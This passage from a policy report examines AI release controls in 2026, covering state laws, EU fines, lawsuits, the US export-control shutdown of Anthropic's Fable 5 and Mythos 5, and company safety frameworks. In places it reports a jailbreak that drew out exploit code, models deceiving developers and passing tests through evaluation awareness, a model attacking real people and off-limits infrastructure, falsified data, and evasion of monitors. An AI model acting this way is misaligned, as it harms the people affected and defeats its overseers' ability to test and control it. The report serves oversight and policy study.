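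Instead, Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law, in September 2025. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

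SB 53 doesn't ban releases, but a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework commits the company to withholding a dangerous model, the state can enforce that commitment, which gives companies a reason to promise less there. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

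New York went through a similar change. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban and made the text largely follow SB 53. The amended law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

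Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Certification would be optional, so a developer could still release an uncertified model without that defence. A lenient certifier would be worse than none, because it would weaken liability without blocking any release.

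### China's filing rule

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials review the filing and can refuse it, so in practice the filing works as a licence. If a company ignores the rules, officials can order it to suspend the service.

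The assessment mainly covers content. Under the accompanying technical standard, companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable. The standard's listed risks include subversion of state power, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model that gives acceptable answers could still deceive its user during a long coding task. The rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, including internal deployment.

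By spring 2025, more than 300 services had completed the filing, so a government can run a compulsory check on many AI products. But checking answers against a list of forbidden topics is easier than finding a rare fault.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Before or after release | Internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or a systemic risk | European Commission | After | Disputed | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
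| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then the courts | Before | Covered, except training and evaluation | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | New model, incident or broken framework | Developer | Report due at release | Risk summaries go to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (final) | Much as in SB 53 | Developer | Report due at release | Much as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
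| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Developer asks for certification | Private certifier | Either | No requirement | Loss of a legal defence |
| China's filing rule | Launch of a public service | Cyberspace Administration | Before | Exempt | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### What a fine is worth

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with revenue below €500 million.

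A company deciding whether to postpone a launch would compare the fine with the cost of waiting. Suppose that a delay of *d* days costs it a share *s* of its revenue on each of those days. With annual revenue *R*, the two costs are equal when

*s* × *d* × *R*/365 = 0.03 × *R*

or *s* × *d* ≈ 11. If customers keep buying the older model and the company loses only 10% of its revenue while it waits, the maximum fine is equivalent to a delay of about 110 days. If it loses a quarter of its revenue, the figure is 44 days. On these numbers, a company that was certain to receive the maximum fine would rather wait several weeks to fix a model.

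However, a company may not be fined at all. If the chance of the maximum fine is 10%, the expected cost is about one day's revenue. A company that loses 10% of its sales during a delay would lose that much in 11 days. Growth weakens the fine further because the Act bases it on the previous year's turnover. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current revenue. A delay may also cause the company to lose customers permanently to a rival, which this calculation leaves out.

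A recall could be far more expensive than a fine. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue from a model's sales in the EU, losing those sales for 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine, and the losses would continue until the Commission was satisfied. A recall is therefore the stronger deterrent, if companies believe the Commission would order one. Doing so could have serious political consequences, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

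The American penalties are tiny by comparison. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The law may still affect such a company by embarrassing it or giving plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit, but the penalty itself is unlikely to change a launch decision.

### Asking the courts to stop development

Without a federal power to stop a release, some Americans have asked judges to act. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Such an order would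 go further than any law in the table because it would cover internal development as well as release.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. They allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance and interfering with other people's computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and self-improving AI.

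The law allows private plaintiffs to sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against an insurer, so this part of the claim has some legal support.

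The harder part is proving that each defendant's next model would be unlawful. Much of the complaint consists of executives' warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These show that the companies knew of a general risk, but do not show that a particular model is dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because it is an actual incident, but it directly implicates only OpenAI. A judge would also have to define "more capable" and supervise the order. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

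State attorneys general have made narrower requests. In September, as part of a lawsuit about harm to children, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so the order could amount to a ban.

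The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating AI companies. A person with knowledge of the inquiry told the press that it concerns whether they broke the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and that the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October for documents on their security incidents and safeguards, which an FTC spokesperson confirmed. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, when the probe became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

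The FTC can compel evidence that journalists and most outside testers never see. Its legal standard fits a company that advertises a model as safe while knowing otherwise. It fits less well when a company openly admits its model sometimes misbehaves, as OpenAI did in Astra's system card. To call releasing such a model unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

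### Proposals for an American power to block

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal law but differ on who should make the final decision. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a binding national framework that would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to test the most powerful models before release. It also asked for independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The executive order that Trump had just signed made testing voluntary and ruled out mandatory approval.

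Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could test a model but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). This would still have improved on Astra's release, because an American agency would have had guaranteed access. But if that agency had the AISI results, it could only have published them or complained.

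Anthropic went further that month, when Amodei wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's legislative framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Loss of control is one of the framework's four categories of catastrophic risk.

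A confidential draft that Politico obtained in October was narrower than that language might suggest. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). SB 53 uses the same figures. Under the draft, a model that falsified research data or broke into a few companies would probably stay on the market unless officials could show that the same tendency might lead to a catastrophe.

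On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for a federal law on frontier models, which Mynavi News (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before starting to train it, before using it internally and before general release. They would also publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed third parties would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could stop its release, and could also stop its training or internal use.
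3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check how safety measures work in practice.
4. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The agency could extend the wait.
5. Models above certain capability levels would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and officials could block the training or deployment of those that did not.

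The second and fifth principles are stop powers. Unlike the EU's, they would apply before release and explicitly cover internal deployment. The fourth is meant to keep people involved in a process that might otherwise run from one model to the next without them. Anthropic says it has begun to act on the principles. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. Both measures are voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse them.

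Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise in stages as safety methods improve. They didn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Without a government role or penalties, the proposal amounts to an industry norm.

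### Objections to a stop power

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to burden its rivals. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made this charge in 2025, saying Anthropic's strategy relied on "fear-mongering". Mandatory testing could burden rivals whatever Anthropic's motives. The Decoder notes that it would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market.

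The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and mostly distrust the industry, UA.News reports. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would also exempt small companies. Neither point addresses the leaked draft, which Anthropic had been privately promoting in Congress. The strongest reply is that a power to stop training would hit Anthropic at least as hard as its competitors. But a company that asks for strict rules in an essay can still bargain for weaker ones in a bill, so the text of any bill is better evidence of its intentions.

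Officials may also lack the competence to use a power to stop releases. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that mandatory testing is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. Officials could block a safe model by mistake. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a power to block releases but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulation.

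AISI's work on Astra suggests that a government laboratory can find serious problems if it gets access, and a law could let agencies hire outside evaluators when they have too few staff. But nobody has shown that an agency could do this for every developer on a fixed deadline, so it matters what the law allows when the agency runs late. If the developer may release the model anyway, understaffing makes release more likely. If it must wait, understaffing delays safe models too, and companies will have a reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget.

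Vague standards cause problems for both developers and regulators. A phrase like "unreasonable risk" leaves developers unsure what they may release and gives their lawyers room to contest any order. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. However, courts have long applied general standards such as reasonable care. Amodei would have an agency set the specific thresholds, which it could revise faster than Congress could amend a law.

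Precise rules can also fail. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits, but he doubts that anyone could write requirements that an uncooperative company couldn't game. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because a misaligned model that can tell it is being tested could pass a test that the law requires. An agency would need some discretion to distrust a passing result, and the companies' lawyers would attack that discretion.

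Other critics consider Amodei's principles too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Officials enforcing such a ban would not have to judge whether a model is aligned, but they would still need a way to measure when a model is too capable.

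### Congress after the midterm elections

Federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republican majority. Democrats won the House and Senate in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill but can expect a chilly response from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a law letting the government stop a release would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Conservatives have not been enthusiastic so far. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in *National Review*.

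The main bargaining point is preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from making their own AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Supporters of preemption argue that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. But if Congress combined broad preemption with a weak federal law, it could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act and put little in their place.

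Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the regulations. UA.News reports that after the October leak, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft bill, including its treatment of state laws. Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models.

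Until Congress passes a law on releasing AI models, a federal official who wants to hold one back has to use a power written for another purpose, as the administration did with an export-control directive in June 2026.

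## How the United States government held back two models in June 2026

Ten days before that directive, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. But by the end of June, his administration had forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, both without a new law from Congress.

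### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models. A developer could ask officials whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, would decide using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

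The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the order sets no waiting period for general release. It also doesn't mention misalignment, so the scheme wouldn't cover a model that habitually deceived its users but was poor at hacking.

The White House had argued for weeks over how strict to be. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the executive order in late May. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). Some developers had already agreed to early access, and on 5 May the administration announced voluntary agreements between several of them and the Commerce Department's CAISI, according to EY.

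### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release with strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Its researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this to Congress.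 He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. People on the government's side told Fox Business that Anthropic brushed off their first warnings (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A person close to the company said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

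Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and disabled both models for every customer that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

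Commerce acted within three days of Fable 5's launch, and the shutdown took hours. The European Commission, by contrast, was still sending questions about the Hugging Face attack nearly four months after it happened. But Fable 5 was already public when Commerce acted, so this was a recall.

### Why the directive shut out Americans too

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. The Commerce Department often makes such rules in public, which takes time. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can also inform one company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item. This "is-informed" letter takes effect at once.

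Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Its letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (National Law Review, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told a House committee that they don't have to sign off on a letter of this kind (S&P Global, 2026), so Commerce was able to act alone.

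The letter affected people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick required a licence for access by any "foreign person" anywhere, a term that covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. Access by an engineer in California on a temporary work visa would require a licence, even if she worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

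In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also use its models through other firms' software, where a foreign employee's request may arrive through an American company's account. The only safe way to comply at once was to switch the models off for everyone.

### Whether the directive was lawful

The letter's legal basis was weaker than its practical effect. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, examines the letter, which Bloomberg had published. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but he barred all foreigners and named no military use. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

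More fundamentally, it is unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who queries Fable 5 gets an answer but not the model's weights (its trained parameters). Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In May 2025, it also rescinded a Biden-era rule, the only one that would have put model weights on the control list. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

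The government has two possible answers. First, Commerce could argue that access lets foreigners extract the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. According to the essay, however, people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives the other answer in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He suggests that some outputs, such as those that would help an enemy carry out a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. He finds the legal framework at least "facially plausible". However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any outputs.

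No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June to have it thrown out but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If the government used such a letter against a model again, its legality would be just as uncertain. This may not matter much to an official who wants to act quickly, because a company facing criminal penalties is likely to comply first and challenge the letter later.

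### The conditions for switching the models back on

On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and extended this permission to Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

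Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also maintains that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, the shutdown took very little away from hackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government's side described a much more serious flaw. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

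The government lifted the controls with conditions. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to have its engineers work alongside the testers, and to set aside some of its computing power for government research. Congress had not required any of this, and Anthropic presented it as voluntary. Some of it extended work that had been under way for nearly two years. Still, a dispute over one jailbreak had given the government a say over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

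### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the government asked it to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

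Altman and Lutnick discussed the model on 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's second-hand account of the conversation, Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Axios' version could describe ordinary coordination between agencies, but Techopedia's sounds like a threat, given that the call came less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

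*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI described the process more mildly in public, saying that it shared the names of customers and the government gave feedback. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company hadn't expected approval of individual customers, or a limit of around 20 partners.

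The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI complied but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the company had permission for a wide launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies.

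General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), he said federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the delay made the model safer, or whether the changes were to the model, its filters or the list of customers.

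The voluntary framework meant to replace this improvised process was ready at about the deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it and would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents, so nobody outside the process could check whether it covered anything beyond hacking, or what would happen to a company that failed the tests and released its model anyway.

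### The argument over unofficial licensing

Critics believe the two episodes amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it "a backdoor licensing regime" built from powers that exist for other purposes. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, said the United States had an "informal" regime without consistent rules or public transparency. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes both and reports a wider worry that, with no published criteria and no appeal, officials could decide which companies reach the market.

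Anthropic's history with the administration gives a specific reason for that worry. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when the government imposed the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls and said they vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, so outsiders could not rule out that they were motivated by a grudge.

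Members of Congress from both parties raised concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports.

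Defenders of the administration give a different account. Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. In his account, officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. He said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work, and he described the export control as a last resort. Officials also told Fox Business that they had warned Anthropic in advance that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. In the defenders' view, Anthropic resisted government oversight that it had requested for years.

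There is a reasonable argument for acting in an emergency without first writing a rule. If officials believe that a public model can help strangers break into computer networks, each day spent drafting a rule leaves those networks exposed. A mistaken 19-day shutdown harms the company and its customers, but they can recover from it, which may not be true of an attack on a power grid or a bank. Kessler made a similar argument when he told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

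The emergency argument supports acting before explaining, but not withholding the explanation permanently. Commerce could have published a summary of the flaw after Anthropic fixed it, when the details would have been less useful to attackers. Until it does, outsiders have to choose between the accounts of Sacks and Anthropic, both interested parties.

The OpenAI case weakens the claim that the administration acted purely out of spite towards Anthropic, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House and also had to wait. But Anthropic got a compulsory order after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept a limited release throughout. The difference might reflect how cooperative each company had been, as officials suggest, or favouritism. With only one case per company, it is hard to tell which.

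The White House official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its best model overnight, so a request from the same government put heavy pressure on it. OpenAI had been cooperating before the Anthropic letter, though, so fear may not have been its only reason for waiting. It also had an interest in staying on good terms with officials who could affect many future launches.

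### Could the same tool stop a misaligned model?

Commerce probably has the power to hold back a misaligned model too, such as one that deceives its users or attacks computers unasked. It acted on Fable 5 without publishing any evidence or convincing a judge, and it could do so again. The power over emerging technology that Lutnick cited doesn't obviously depend on whether the danger comes from a bad user or from the model itself.

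In other ways, though, export controls are a poor fit. They determine who may receive a technology, and vetting customers does little about misalignment. Restoring selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June was a sensible response to a jailbreak, since a company defending a power grid is unlikely to use a jailbreak to attack the grid. But the model could still exceed its permissions while working for that company.

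The directive also led to a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked customers' identity documents could obey an identical directive and keep selling the model to Americans. If Commerce refused licences for foreign sales, the developer would still lose a lot of money, but the model would stay in use in the United States. Reddie notes that export restrictions have so far not applied to open-weight models.

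Later tests suggest that the June and July reviews did not deal with misalignment. The government cleared Mythos 5 on 30 June, and in July the model tried to attack real people during the AISI evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model that OpenAI released on 9 July, often attacked off-limits infrastructure and falsified data in simulated tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Officials had spent weeks examining both models, but their public statements were about jailbreaks and hacking ability.

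They could look for more, as AISI did with Astra, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both let CAISI examine models before release. A model good enough at hacking to count as "covered" could also do serious damage if it misbehaved, so the two kinds of test would often apply to the same models. If officials ran alignment tests during the 30 days, the voluntary scheme would give Commerce the evidence it currently lacks, and Commerce could act on it with a binding is-informed letter. An administration would still have to be willing to do so. Critics fear that officials will punish companies they dislike, but officials could also allow the release of a misaligned model from a company they favour, and nobody outside would see the test results.

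The letter restricted part of Anthropic's internal deployment because it covered the company's foreign employees. It did not stop American staff from using the model in their own work, so any limit on that use would have had to come from the company's own rules. Rozenshtein warned that such controls might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. That would do more harm with a misaligned model, because repairing it may take months of study and retraining. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak with a new filter in under three weeks.

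## Company safety thresholds and industry agreements

In most 2026 cases where a frontier model stayed off the market, the developer made the decision. The leading developers have published rules meant to settle such cases in advance and have signed agreements with governments. But when a company held back a model, its written rules usually weren't the reason.

### How a safety framework decides a release

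A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards to apply, or whether to halt, based on test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follow similar steps but differ sharply on what happens if the safeguards are inadequate.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
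| Test | Evaluations designed to detect each level | A written argument about risk, with no fixed list of tests |
| Safeguard | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | At least the present protections against weapons misuse; reporting on misalignment |
| Sign-off | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
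| If safeguards fall short | No release at High; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Delay in certain situations, which depend on what rivals are doing |

For hacking, OpenAI's High level covers a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Tests can't establish exactly when a model crosses a threshold, so OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed one because it can't rule that out. This is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model.

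OpenAI's framework sets its threshold for harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that falsifies its users' data or breaks into a few companies' systems would do far less harm than that.

OpenAI's executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a release, which looks like a veto on paper. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must also approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a launch doesn't have to wait for one. However, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

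### Thresholds for misalignment

Companies' safety frameworks are much stronger on dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do, than on misalignment. A misalignment threshold would concern what a model tends to do without being asked, such as lying about its work.

OpenAI lists several traits related to misalignment, including deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining safeguards, as "research categories", which have no level at which a release must stop. They matter mainly once a model has reached the High or Critical level in another area. For example, if a model with High hacking ability is found to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't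 state how much assurance is required.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant for complying with Californian and European law and comes closer to setting a misalignment threshold. It sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model can operate so stealthily that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

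The tiers also describe what a model can do more than what it is inclined to do. OpenAI itself judges whether GPT-6 Astra's occasional success in getting past one of the company's monitors counts as evading detection "reliably".

Anthropic has a threshold with misalignment in its name. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such systems make a strong argument that their models will not do this, but it commits itself only to describing its models' capabilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in its risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reads the commitment the same way. Anthropic expects to follow its own recommendation but does not guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting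 and manipulating tests.

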